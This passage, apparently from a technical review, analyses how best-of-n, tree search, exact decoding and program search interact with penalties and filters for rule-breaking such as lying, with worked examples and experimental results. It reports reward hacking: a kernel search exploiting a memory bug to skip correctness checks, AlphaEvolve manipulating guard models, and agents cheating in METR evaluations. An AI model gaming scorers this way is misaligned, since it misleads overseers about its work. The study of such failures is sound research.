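They also rescale values before selecting, so that the lowest value in the tree becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. As a result, a large penalty can make the search slow to favor the best reply. Suppose the replies in the three-reply example are three actions, and the developer sets the penalty for lying at 1,000 to be safe. The lie then scores −992, the ordinary reply 1 and the excellent reply 3. Once the search has tried the lie, the difference between the two honest replies shrinks to 0.2% of the range. With c = 1, the excellent reply would need about 950,000 visits to get half of the total. With a penalty of 8, the difference is two thirds of the range, and a few dozen visits are enough once the search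 has tried all three. Best-of-n doesn't have this problem, because it uses only the order of the scores.

### How far ahead the search looks

Search depth matters most for scores that count everyone's lies, because they can favour telling one lie to prevent two. Suppose an assistant has to tell two colleagues why a meeting was cancelled. If it gives the true reason, each of them will lie to a client three steps later. If it gives a false reason, neither will. Each lie that counts carries a penalty of 6 points, and the search adds up the penalties over the steps it examines.

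| Steps examined | Assistant lies now | Assistant tells the truth | Choice if all lies count | Choice if only the present lie counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | −6 | 0 | Truth | Truth |
| 4 or more | −6 | −12 | Lie | Truth |

(The two score columns count all lies.) The two rules give the same answer with a short search but different answers with a search that examines four steps, so a test that uses only a short search would miss the difference.

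The result also depends on how the search counts future lies. If each colleague lies only with probability q, the assistant's lie gets the better score only if 2q is above 1. If the search discounts later lies by a factor of 0.9 per step, as the back-up step in many programs does, the assistant's lie gets the better score only if the colleagues' lies come within six steps.

A value function can substitute for search depth, because a search that stops after one step uses it to estimate everything that follows. If the value function has learned that telling the truth now leads to two lies later, a one-step search will already choose to lie. Deeper search reveals consequences that the value function does not account for.

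Counting only the present lie removes the incentive to prevent other lies, but a finite penalty can still fail if the search looks far enough ahead. Suppose a lie brings one extra task point at every later step. A search that examines five later steps rejects the lie because the penalty is larger than the gain of 5. If the search examines seven, the gain of 7 exceeds the penalty. The developer therefore has to set the penalty above the largest gain that the deepest search could find. A filter that removes the lying action from the tree works at any depth, provided it recognizes the action as a lie.

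### Scoring unfinished outputs

When a value function misjudges an unfinished reply, the error affects every reply that could follow from it, whereas a reward model's error on a finished reply affects only that reply's ranking. If the value function scores a beginning too low, the search drops it and never generates its continuations. If the score is too high, the search uses its compute on continuations of a bad beginning, and all the finished candidates may share the same mistake.

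Small errors also add up over a long answer. If a search keeps one partial answer at each step and has a 95% chance of keeping a good one, it still has a good one after 20 steps only 36% of the time. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) says the idea that long horizons amplify learning errors is folklore in many parts of machine learning. It proposes backtracking, or occasionally erasing text the model has already written, and proves guarantees for this under specific assumptions about the errors.

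The value of a beginning can also reasonably be defined as either the average score when the policy writes the rest or the best score that any continuation could reach. Under a penalty of 4, suppose that one beginning leads to an ordinary honest reply (1 point) 90% of the time and to the lie (4 points) 10% of the time. Another always leads to an excellent honest reply (3 points). The first has an average of 1.3 and a maximum of 4, while the second has 3 for both. A search guided by the maximum picks the first beginning, which can lead to the lie. A search guided by the average picks the second, so it can hide the gap in the encoding that lets the lie score highest.

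Training data for value functions usually come from having the policy complete a partial response several times and recording the results. This gives little information about rare violations. If the policy lies in 1% of completions, a sample of 16 will contain no lies 85% of the time, so the data will show no lies for most such partial responses.

*Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) analyses how noise affects the choice between beginnings. In its model, the estimated value is the true value plus a limited bias and a normally distributed error. A beginning is viable if some continuation reaches the right answer, and a dead end otherwise. Suppose there is no bias and only one beginning is viable, with a true value two standard deviations of the error above all the others. A dead end still gets the highest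 estimate 8% of the time when there is one dead end, 34% of the time when there are ten, and 68% when there are a hundred.

The calculation assumes that only one beginning is viable, however many candidates there are. If a fixed share of the candidates is viable instead, the noise acts like regressional Goodhart. It weakens the search but doesn't explain why more candidates would make the results worse. Systematic errors can explain that. Joo and Klabjan accept that a value function may misjudge many similar beginnings in the same way, but they treat those errors separately.

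### Guided search in mathematics

Mathematics is convenient for testing guided search because a program can check the final answer. The scorers in these experiments, usually called verifiers or process reward models, estimate either whether the steps so far are correct or how likely the solution is to reach the right answer.

*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) compared guided search with drawing many independent solutions. The guided search was step-level beam search, a form of guided decoding. At each step, the model generates eight continuations of each partial solution, the verifier scores them all, and the search keeps the best eighth. The models were Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B, and the problems came from GSM8K (school arithmetic) and MATH (competition problems).

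Their measure was coverage, the share of problems for which at least one finished solution is right. Guided search had much higher coverage than independent draws when each produced one finished solution, but lower coverage when each produced 32. The table shows the difference in coverage, in percentage points, for DeepSeekMath on the five difficulty levels of MATH. The verifier in these runs estimated the chance of reaching a right answer.

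| Finished solutions | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +11.6 | +23.0 | +21.3 | +17.7 | +7.0 |
| 32 | −3.1 | −6.0 | −15.6 | −19.3 | −23.9 |

The loss was largest on the hardest problems, which guided search is meant to help with. It reached 32.8 points on Level 5 problems when the training data contained none from that level. A verifier that scored the correctness of each step did even worse, losing up to 43.8 points on the five levels. Guided search lost even though it used more computation per finished solution, generating eight candidate steps for each one it kept.

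Yu and colleagues traced most of the failures to the verifier. They tested whether a partial solution could still lead to a correct answer by having the model complete it several times and checking the results. In 77–89% of the failed searches, the model had produced viable partial solutions at some step, but the verifier had ranked them all too low to be kept. Increasing the number of candidates while keeping the number of paths fixed didn't help and sometimes made the results worse, which suggests that the verifier's errors were systematic as well as random.

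Two changes to the selection step raised the rate of keeping a viable beginning. Choosing among candidates at random, while favouring those with higher scores, raised it by 1.6 to 11.8 points. Completing each beginning once and using only the same verifier's score for the finished solution raised it by 1.7 to 6.0 points. The second change helped even though a single completion is a noisy sample of what might follow, so the verifier was evidently better at judging whole solutions than parts of them.

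Coverage doesn't measure whether a system can pick out the right solution at the end, and it favors independent draws because they never discard anything. In *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025) compared each method's final answers on 23 sets of problems, using a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model with its own verifier.

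Best-of-8 averaged 72.7% accuracy. Beam search reached 71.9%, and Monte Carlo tree search, the kind of search AlphaZero uses, reached 71.2%. Neither difference was statistically significant, but both tree searches generated considerably more text. At least one of eight independent solutions was right 79.8% of the time, so the model often found right answers that the verifier did not rank first.

Cinquin and colleagues also measured how well the verifier's scores predicted a correct final answer. The correlation was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and 0.37 ten steps earlier, so the scores are least reliable early on, when discarding a partial solution does the most harm. Their version of Monte Carlo tree search avoids this problem by completing each path and scoring only finished solutions. It had the best average rank among the tree searches.

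Tree search did slightly better than best-of-n in *Don't Get Lost in the Trees* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025). Monte Carlo tree search solved 83.8% of GSM8K problems and 37.4% of MATH problems, while best-of-n solved 81.9% and 35.2%. But tree search generated about 13 times as much text on GSM8K and 24 times as much on MATH, so the comparison doesn't show that tree search uses computation more efficiently.

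Wang and colleagues found that verifiers gave very different scores to correct solutions of the same problem, so the search jumped between paths and left many unfinished. They made the scores less noisy by changing the verifier's training and averaging the scores of several verifiers, and they merged partial solutions that meant the same thing. With these changes, tree search reached 85.3% and 40.0% and generated less than half as much text as before.

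Joo and Klabjan changed the selection rule but not the verifier. Their search keeps a set of partial answers chosen for both high scores and variety, so that one overrated idea can't fill the whole set. They report average improvements of 17–35% over ordinary guided search, and better results than the other methods in 14 of 16 settings.

These experiments suggest that a more elaborate search doesn't always come closer to the optimum, because a tree search with a poor value function can miss the best output under the developer's score. If that output breaks a moral rule, the value function's errors could keep the search from finding it, and a better value function would remove that protection. The experiments measured correct answers, not rule compliance, so they don't show how often this happens.

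### Exact search in translation

An exact search always finds the highest-scoring text. For most scores this is impossible because there are far too many possible texts. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, did it for translation models by using the model's own probability as the score. Because each additional token can only lower a translation's probability, the search can drop any beginning that is already less probable than the best complete translation found so far.

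They translated 2,169 sentences from English into German with one fixed model and compared the results by BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. Greedy search takes the most probable token at each step, and beam search with width 10 keeps the ten most probable partial translations.

| Search method | BLEU | Missed the optimum | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
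| Greedy | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search, width 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

The most probable translation was empty for more than half of the sentences, and for almost all of those longer than 40 tokens. Ordinary translation worked because the search usually failed to find the most probable translation. Three other models had the same fault, including a highly optimized one whose most probable translation was empty for 25.8% of sentences.

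Even a good model can assign its highest probability to an empty translation. If every token of a 20-token translation has a probability of 0.7, the whole translation has a probability of 0.7²⁰, or 0.08%. An empty translation with a probability of 0.1% is more probable, although sampling would produce it only once in a thousand times.

Stahlberg and Byrne then required every translation to be at least a quarter as long as the source sentence. This removed the empty translations, but many of the new optima were only 30–50% as long as the source. The model's probabilities favoured short translations in general, and the empty one was the extreme case. A filter that removes only the worst output a developer has seen can fail in the same way, because the search then returns another output with the same fault.

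Correcting more fully for length worked much better. On the 48.3% of sentences used for this test, fixing the length at that of the human translation gave exact search a BLEU score of 37.9, compared with 37.0 for ordinary beam search, but that length isn't known in advance. Dividing each translation's log-probability by its length raised exact search's BLEU score from 27.2 to 36.4. Stahlberg and Byrne conclude that this doesn't fix the underlying problem, but it left exact search only 0.6 points behind the best beam search.

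Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, argue that even a perfectly trained model would have an empty optimum if its training data contained a little repetitive noise, so an empty optimum does not show a fault in the model. Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰ equally good abstracts for a scientific paper, and a fraction ε of the training examples contain one of ten bad texts instead. One of the bad texts is the most probable output unless ε is below about 8 × 10⁻³⁰. With only 20 good texts, a bad text would be the most probable output only if ε were above one third.

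The same problem occurs in language models. For LLaMA-7B, the most probable reply was empty for 70.7% of 1,000 prompts. The figure was 16% for Alpaca and 7.7% for Guanaco, two versions trained to follow instructions. Training on complete answers thus made empty replies less common, but some of the most probable replies were poor in other ways, such as repeating the prompt. The most probable reply was usually sensible when the prompt had a single factual answer, and more often empty when the prompt was open-ended.

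When Yoshida and colleagues fixed the output length in smaller translation and story models, the highest-scoring outputs were nearly always fluent if that length was long enough. They tested this only up to 12 tokens because longer searches required too much computation. The computation required also makes it hard to check whether long answers from today's much larger models have the same problem.

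Their explanation implies that search removes some kinds of error and amplifies others. If a model misspells each word with probability 0.1, a sampled 100-word story contains ten mistakes on average, and only about one in 38,000 contains none. (The paper gives this probability as 10⁻¹⁰⁰, but that is the probability that every word is misspelled.) The most probable story still has no mistakes, because each word is more likely to be right than wrong. But suppose a model gives the same lie, word for word, in 0.1% of its replies and spreads its honest replies evenly over 10,000 wordings. The lie is then ten times as probable as any single honest reply, so an exact search for the most probable reply will always return it.

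## Program search and long-running agents working against an automatic scorer

Automatic scorers also guide work on longer tasks, such as writing fast software, in two ways. In program search, an outer loop repeatedly uses a model to generate candidate programs, scores each one and keeps the best. A long-running agent instead works on one task for hours, and evaluators often score only the result. The agent may still aim for a high score, but it has to infer how the evaluators will calculate it.

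### How program search works

AlphaEvolve is a program-search system from Google DeepMind. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tried it on 67 mathematical problems. Its loop has five steps:

1. Start with a few simple programs and an evaluator, which is code that runs a program and returns a number.
2. Select some of the higher-scoring programs as parents.
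3. Ask a language model to write altered versions of them.
4. Run and score the new programs.
5. Add the better ones to the population and return to step 2.

The search changes only the programs, not the evaluator that scores them. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) tells mathematicians who want to use AlphaEvolve that the system optimizes whatever the evaluator measures.

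Program search can reach outputs that best-of-n almost never would, because each round builds on high-scoring outputs from earlier rounds. Suppose a shortcut takes three edits, and the model makes each one in 1% of its revisions. A single attempt would contain all three about one time in a million. But if each edit raises the score, the search keeps it and builds on it, so it needs about 100 tries per edit, or 300 in total. Program search is therefore not bound by the best-of-n limit, under which a reply with probability p per sample is returned with probability at most np. The advantage disappears if the first edits lower the score, since the search will usually drop them.

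*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a program whose shortcut inflates its score can be chosen as a parent so often that most later programs in the population inherit the shortcut.

Georgiev and colleagues wrote the rules of their problems into the evaluator, using both penalties and filters. In one problem, the goal was to find a large set of whole numbers up to N in which no pair breaks a certain rule. The score was the size of the set divided by N, minus 1 for each pair that broke the rule. The size divided by N can't exceed 1, so any set with a positive score obeys the rule. In another problem, the goal was to pack squares inside a larger square, and any packing with overlaps scored minus infinity, which filtered it out.

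Program search gives a reason to use finite penalties that doesn't arise with best-of-n. A program that breaks a rule may be a few edits away from an excellent one that obeys it. With a finite penalty, the loop can keep such a program as a parent and give higher scores to revisions that reduce the violations, whereas a penalty of minus infinity gives every program that breaks the rule the same score. Georgiev and colleagues found that gradually changing scores sometimes guided the search better. When they looked for seven cylinders that all touch one another, a score based on the distances between them worked better than a count of the cylinders that touched would have.

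### A correctness check with a gap

*The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that the company Sakana AI built to speed up kernels, the small programs that do a neural network's calculations on a graphics chip. Language models first translate an operation into a working kernel. In each later round, the system shows them up to five correct kernels, ordered from slowest to fastest, and samples four new proposals. It filters out proposals that don't give the same results as the original code and scores the rest by their measured speed.

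Sakana AI said that the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code that let it avoid the correctness check in a small percentage of cases. A Twitter user discovered this while testing the published kernels, and the company then made the evaluation code more robust. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) reports that the company also publicly admitted the problem after outside analysts failed to verify its claimed speedups.

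Even a small percentage of incorrect kernels passing the filter can matter when the search ranks by speed. The hardware limits how fast a correct kernel can run, because it has to do the whole calculation, but an incorrect one can skip work and appear far faster. The speeds of the incorrect kernels that pass then have a heavier upper tail than those of the correct ones. Wachi and colleagues proved that, under this condition, best-of-n selects the incorrect ones more often as n grows.

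Lange, Sun and colleagues at Sakana AI later measured how much such loopholes could inflate results. In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025), they ran a newer version of the search on 200 tasks from KernelBench, the public benchmark that the first system had used. The average speedup was 3.13 times, but it fell to 1.49 times when they excluded tasks with exploitable flaws. Some kernels passed the benchmark's checks with fake speedups of 50 to 120 times.

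We can't infer from the drop how many kernels had fake speedups, because a few extreme values can dominate an average. A single fake 100-fold speedup among 200 tasks raises the average by about 0.5. The benchmark's flaws were ordinary. Some tasks had outputs so small that rounding errors could swamp them, and each kernel was tested on only one input configuration. Lange and colleagues built a replacement benchmark that varies the inputs and starting values.

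*Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) filtered Sakana AI's published kernels after the search had finished. For each of 59 tasks, it took the fastest correct kernel and moved on to the next fastest if a review judged the first to be gaming the test. This can recover a good kernel only if the original search produced one, and a search that spent most of its rounds refining a shortcut may have produced few.

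Vesper, the system in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, filters programs during the search. A second agent inspects each program that passes evaluation, and Vesper excludes suspected shortcuts from the pool of parents. *AlgoEvo* (2026) discards a whole run if the agent bypasses the shared evaluator, so no gain in score can make up for the violation.

### Rules missing from the score

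Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, searched for programs that shrink the memory a language model keeps of the text it has read. Each program had to choose which entries to keep within a fixed limit. One revision happened to delete the code that enforced the limit. The revised program kept every entry, and the evaluator gave it an artificially high score because nothing checked the limit.

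In the earlier formula g − eM, the penalty M for exceeding the budget was zero, so any violation that improved accuracy raised the score. The loop rewarded even a careless edit that exceeded the budget, so the program didn't need to plan to cheat. Poudel and colleagues fixed the evaluator by adding the missing rule as a filter, which rejected violations as invalid output instead of treating them as low-quality output.

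A program found by search may not meet a requirement that is in the prompt but not in the score. Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve for a way to tile square grids of every size, but scored the programs only on grids whose side length was a perfect square. The search found a program that was optimal for all the perfect squares they tested but inconsistent for other sizes.

An evaluator can also check a rule too loosely. Georgiev and colleagues report a "cheating phenomenon" in which the system exploited such checks. For example, if an evaluator tests only certain points to check that a function is positive, the function can dip below zero between them.

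The logic-puzzle experiment comes closest to a moral rule. AlphaEvolve had to write questions for three guards, one who always tells the truth, one who always lies and one who does either depending on the question. Cheap language models played the guards, and the score was the average prize money over 36 arrangements of guards and doors. A logically perfect strategy should have earned $110 every time, but it averaged only $83 because the models misunderstood its complicated questions.

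Clearer wording raised the average to $94. The search then moved on to questions that manipulated the models into abandoning their roles, and eventually reached $110. Both the policy and the score contributed to the manipulation. The language model proposed it after identifying the guards' confusion as the obstacle, and the loop kept the versions that earned more.

A penalty of more than $16 for manipulation would have ranked the $94 strategy first. But the evaluator would also have needed a test for manipulation. The wording changed gradually, through intermediate versions that earned $96, $98 and $103, so someone would have had to decide where clear phrasing became trickery.

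Developers often discover what the score is missing only by running the search. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of AlphaEvolve's users, describes experts spending many months finding hidden constraints that would guide the search to valid solutions. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), the researchers similarly ran a small search and then worked out why the results on separate tests lagged behind the optimized score. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) says users have to design an "unhackable evaluator" by hand.

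### When the policy's habits hold

A rule can hold even when the score has no penalty for breaking it, if the model rarely proposes violations. *AgenticEvolve* (2026) reports an audit of 90 runs, plus 13 earlier attempts, in which agents wrote and tested programs. In the 90 runs, 120 of the 131 failed evaluations produced an error message showing where the evaluator's file was. No program or script used this information, and no run read the hidden test cases. Two runs deliberately used error messages to get extra feedback, but neither obtained hidden data.

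Finding no cases of cheating in 103 runs is good evidence that an opportunity to cheat doesn't always lead to cheating, but weaker evidence that cheating is very rare. If the runs are comparable, the result rules out only rates above about 3% per run, at 95% confidence.

Program search can also build on a model's rare lapses. Suppose a loop revises sales letters and scores them by the number of orders they bring in. The prompt forbids false claims, but the evaluator doesn't check for them. If the model adds a false claim in 0.1% of its revisions, a thousand revisions have a 63% chance of including at least one. If a letter with a false claim brings in enough orders, it becomes a parent, and later letters inherit the claim unless a revision removes it. The model is no more likely to add a false claim than before, but the loop now starts from letters that already contain one. With best-of-n,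 each batch starts again with a 0.1% chance of a false claim per letter.

None of these projects compared two encodings of the same rule while keeping the rest of the search unchanged. The nearest case is in *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of examples of unexpected AI behaviour. Samvelyan and colleagues searched for prompts that make a model give unsafe replies, using a reward model to rate how unsafe each reply was. The search began to favour prompts that made the reward model mistake safe replies for unsafe ones. A judge that compared replies instead of scoring them was more resilient. This improved the detection of unsafe replies, but the researchers didn't test whether a penalty or a filter works better after a violation is detected.

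### Agents that infer the score

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 to estimate its 50% time horizon. This is how long a person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. It isn't how long the model can run continuously, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains.

METR (2026) detected cheating more often in one model than in any public model it had tested with the same basic agent setup. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment or using strategies that the task disallows. The model's estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted these attempts.

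| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. Discarding the attempts left no data for several informative long tasks, and 270 hours is far beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably. If the loopholes had been closed, the model would have solved some of those tasks and failed others, so its time horizon would probably have fallen between the two extremes. Based on other benchmark results and the long-term trend, METR judged that the model's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond the state of the art.

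Counting cheating as success puts no penalty on breaking the rule against it, while counting it as failure removes the benefit of cheating. But METR applied all three treatments to the same recorded attempts, so the table can't show how a stricter score would have changed the model's behaviour.

The agent also differs from a candidate in program search because no outer loop ranks its possible actions by their final scores. It takes one course of action, guided by its training and its reasoning about the task. Some of METR's tasks accept intermediate submissions, which makes the process more like program search if the agent can learn from the results.

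An agent can be wrong about how its work will be scored. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that OpenAI agents that attacked the company Hugging Face during a July evaluation seemed mainly motivated by understanding the scorer, and that some of their beliefs about it were wrong. An agent may break a rule because it wrongly expects no check, or avoid an act because it wrongly expects one. The developer's written rule affects such an agent only if training, instructions or feedback have led the agent to expect that rule.

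This makes it hard to separate the effects of search and training. NIST, the US standards agency, says developers have to design reinforcement learning tasks carefully so that models don't settle on unintended ways to earn reward. A model trained on flawed tasks may keep looking for loopholes in new tasks, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites suggestive evidence of this from one family of models. More reasoning during a task may also help the model find a loophole it would otherwise have missed.

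MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes many recent cases of reward hacking as apparently deliberate, with models reasoning explicitly about how evaluators will grade them. That reasoning takes place during the task, but training may have taught the model to do it. METR adds that the wording of prompts and task instructions can influence cheating rates. METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol didn't vary the model's training and the amount of reasoning separately, so we can't tell from it how much each contributed to the cheating.

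## Testing an encoding and limiting the search

Most developers in these projects found the gap in their score only after a search had exploited it. A developer who uses best-of-n can look for gaps before deployment by running the search on stored replies and counting how often the top-scoring reply breaks the rule. If the count is too high, the developer can change the encoding or limit how strongly the search selects.

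### The test procedure

1. Fix the policy, including its instructions and sampling settings, and draw one large pool of replies to each of many test prompts.
2. Score the whole pool under each encoding.
3. Judge whether the replies break the rule, using a check that played no part in any of the scores.
4. For each encoding, estimate the violation rate of best-of-n at n = 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and plot it.
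5. Compare the upper tails: how many permitted replies, and how many forbidden ones, get very high scores.
6. Work out the largest n for which the pool supports a conclusion.

Every encoding ranks the same replies, so any difference between the curves comes from the encodings. All the curves start at the policy's own violation rate.

Building the pool of replies takes the most computation. Coste and colleagues drew 12,500 replies to each of 1,000 prompts from a model with only 1.4 billion parameters, and generating and scoring them took about 700 hours of computing on A100 graphics chips.

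The check in step 3 needs to have different errors from the score. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) judged the selected answers with a second reward model trained on a separate part of the data. It predicted human preferences well up to n = 64, but they expected its estimates to become too high at larger n, because strong search would eventually exploit the errors the two models share.

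People are a better check, and they don't have to read the whole pool. If the pool for a prompt holds 10,000 replies, the winner of a random batch of 1,000 comes from the 46 highest-scoring replies 99% of the time. A developer can have people read those 46 for a sample of prompts and use an automatic check for the rest.

### Estimating the curve from one pool

Nakano and colleagues describe an estimator for best-of-n that averages over every possible batch of n replies from a pool of N. Best-of-100 can also be measured by repeatedly drawing 100 replies and keeping the winner, but this wastes most of the replies.

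It sorts the pool from the lowest score to the highest. The reply in position i wins a batch if the batch contains it and the other n − 1 replies all come from the i − 1 positions below. Its share of the wins is therefore

C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The estimated violation rate is the sum of these shares over the forbidden replies. One pool gives the whole curve, and the estimate is unbiased, meaning that it would be right on average over many pools.

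Suppose a pool of 1,000 from the three-reply example contains 989 ordinary replies, 10 excellent ones and one lie. With a penalty of 4, the lie ranks first and wins 10% of the time at n = 100. With a penalty of 6, the ten excellent replies rank above it, and it wins 3.5% of the time. The true rates are 9.5% and 3.5%.

An estimate from a single pool can still be misleading. A pool of 1,000 contains no lie 37% of the time, and the estimated rate is then zero at every n. The estimate is also noisy when n is close to N. At n = N there is only one possible batch, so the estimate depends entirely on the top-scoring reply. Using many prompts, and pools several times larger than the largest n, reduces both problems.

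Tied scores need a rule for how to count them. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026), which compares best-of-n with training for image generators, gives each item in a tied group the group's average verdict. On average, this gives the same result as breaking ties at random. With a penalty of exactly 5, the lie in the pool above ties with the ten excellent replies, so each of the top eleven positions counts as one eleventh of a lie.

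Developers should group related replies when calculating error bars. A thousand replies to one prompt give little evidence about other prompts, and ten rewordings of a question are close to being one prompt. *RGDT-Bench* (2026), a test of decisions made under written rules, uses a jackknife, which leaves out one group of related items at a time, recalculates the result and estimates the uncertainty from the spread. When it compares two scorers, it removes the same group from both. A developer can compare two encodings in the same way, by removing the same group of related prompts from both.

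### How many draws the test needs

If a policy breaks the rule at a rate p, best-of-n returns a forbidden reply with probability at most np, whatever the score rewards. A developer who wants best-of-1,000 to break the rule in less than 1% of cases therefore needs no more than a policy with p of 0.00001 or less.

To establish such a rate, the developer draws m replies and checks them for violations. If the true rate is p, the probability of finding none is (1 − p)ᵐ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/m, so finding none rules out higher rates at 95% confidence. For a bound of 0.00001, the developer needs 300,000 replies. If the sample contains one violation, the bound rises to about 4.7/m, and the developer needs about 474,000 replies.

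In general, the clean sample has to be 300 times as large as n to keep violations below 1%, so a clean sample of 10,000 replies is large enough only up to n = 33.

The 3/m rule assumes independent draws, ideally each with a new prompt. If the developer draws 300 replies to each of 1,000 prompts, the sample has 300,000 replies but may miss a topic on which the model always lies. A topic that makes up 0.1% of prompts has a 37% chance of not appearing among the 1,000.

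A policy that lies once in 1,000 replies, as in the three-reply example, can't pass this test. It can still be safe to search if its lies get low scores, which is why the procedure compares the upper tails. Wachi and colleagues derive two simpler versions of their bounds for this comparison. These use the average number of replies in a batch of n that score above a chosen value t.

- If the batch contains at least γ forbidden replies above t and at most α permitted ones, with α below 1, the search breaks the rule with probability at least (1 − α)(1 − e^−γ).
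- If it contains at least γ permitted replies above t and at most α forbidden ones, the search breaks the rule with probability at most α + e^−γ.

With a penalty of 4 and t = 3.5, a batch of 1,000 replies contains on average one lie above t and no honest replies above t, so the lying rate is at least 63%. With a penalty of 6 and t = 2.5, a batch of the same size contains on average ten excellent replies above t and no lies above t, so the lying rate is at most 0.005%.

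In practice, the developer has to estimate these numbers, and the same 300,000 draws are enough. With a penalty of 6, the draws would include about 300 lies, all scoring below t. Finding no lies above t bounds their rate at 0.00001, so best-of-1,000 returns a lie at most about 1% of the time. The developer should choose t before looking at the results, because setting it just above the highest-scoring lie would make the bound look better than it is.

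### Why a good curve does not justify a larger n

If violations stay flat or quality keeps rising up to the largest n tested, the trend may not continue at larger n, because a violation too rare to appear in the pool has no effect on the curve. Suppose a policy gives a top-scoring lie once in 100,000 replies. A pool of 10,000 replies contains no such lie 90% of the time, so the measured violation rate is usually zero at every n up to 10,000. Best-of-100,000 would return the lie 63% of the time.

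The shape of the curve doesn't help either, because the expected true score can have more than one turning point.

The estimator also assumes that the candidates are independent. In tree search and program search, earlier scores influence later candidates, so the developer can't use a stored pool to tell what the search would have found. The developer has to rerun the whole search at each budget and count the violations. Wachi and colleagues suggest that tree search and program search may amplify a filter's errors more than best-of-n does, though they did not test this.

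### Choosing n and softening the choice

The simplest limit is a smaller n. HedgeTune, the method from Khalaf and colleagues, chooses n with a one-time calibration. The developer collects proxy and true scores for a sample of replies, and the algorithm converts each proxy score to a position u between 0 and 1. It then looks for the n at which the average true score stops changing, which is where

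the average of true score × (1 + n ln u) × uⁿ⁻¹ over all positions is zero.

The factor 1 + n ln u is positive above u = e^(−1/n) and negative below it. At n = 100 this threshold is about 0.99, so increasing n slightly would move probability towards the top 1% of replies. HedgeTune stops when the gains above the threshold equal the losses below it.

The calibration needs true scores, which the developer might get from a judge too resource-intensive to use on every candidate. The calibration also maximizes the average, which can hide violations, as in the earlier example where the best average came with lies in 14% of replies.

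If honesty alone is the true score, the developer also has to check that the n HedgeTune finds is at a peak in the honesty rate and not a trough. With a penalty of 6, the rate stops changing near n = 95, where lying is most common.

Soft best-of-n keeps the batch large but makes the choice less strict. It picks a candidate at random, with probability proportional to e^(s × score), where s is the parameter Khalaf and colleagues call λ. At s = 0 all candidates are equally likely, and as s grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-n. For a fixed s and a very large batch, it approaches the ideal solution to KL-penalized reinforcement learning with β = 1/s. In the three-reply example with a penalty of 4 and s = 1, 1.9% of that solution's replies contain a lie, however many candidates the system draws.

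Soft best-of-n with a tuned s, a milder rule, beat ordinary best-of-n by about 10% of the true reward in Khalaf and colleagues' artificial test. With trained reward models, tuning s reached the peak of the true score without the later decline. Where the proxy consistently disagreed with the true score, the best setting was s = 0, which ignores the proxy entirely.

Best-of-Poisson runs best-of-n with a random n, equal to one plus a draw from a Poisson distribution with mean μ. Khalaf and colleagues show that, when the proxy scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the result is within 0.007 nats of the ideal KL-penalized solution with the same average proxy score. A developer can therefore imitate different strengths of training by changing μ.

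The random batch size gives no protection by itself. With an average of 100 candidates and a penalty of 4, best-of-Poisson produces lies in 9.5% of replies, the same as best-of-100. Its true score rose and then fell as μ increased, so the developer still has to tune μ.

### Pessimism about unusual replies

Huang and colleagues limit selection by coverage, the average probability ratio introduced earlier. Let C be the coverage of the selected replies and ε² the proxy's average squared error. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the proxy can overrate the selected replies by at most

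√(C × ε²)

on average. For best-of-n, C is n²/(2n − 1), or about n/2, so the guarantee gets weaker as n grows. In the earlier example of one overrated reply in 10,000, ε² is 0.0001. At n = 10,000 the bound is 0.71 points, and the actual error is 0.63 if the extra point always wins.

Their method, InferenceTimePessimism, subtracts a penalty for chi-squared divergence, which equals C − 1. The method is called pessimistic because it allows for the possibility that the proxy is wrong about replies whose probability rises a lot. The best policy under this penalty follows the same cutoff rule as constrained pessimistic sampling, but without a filter. The algorithm implements this policy by rejection sampling, drawing replies and accepting each one with a suitable probability.

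Suppose the charge in the three-reply example is 0.05 × (C − 1) and the penalty for lying is 4. The resulting policy lies in 3.1% of replies and gives the excellent reply in 21%. More draws bring the system closer to these figures but not past them.

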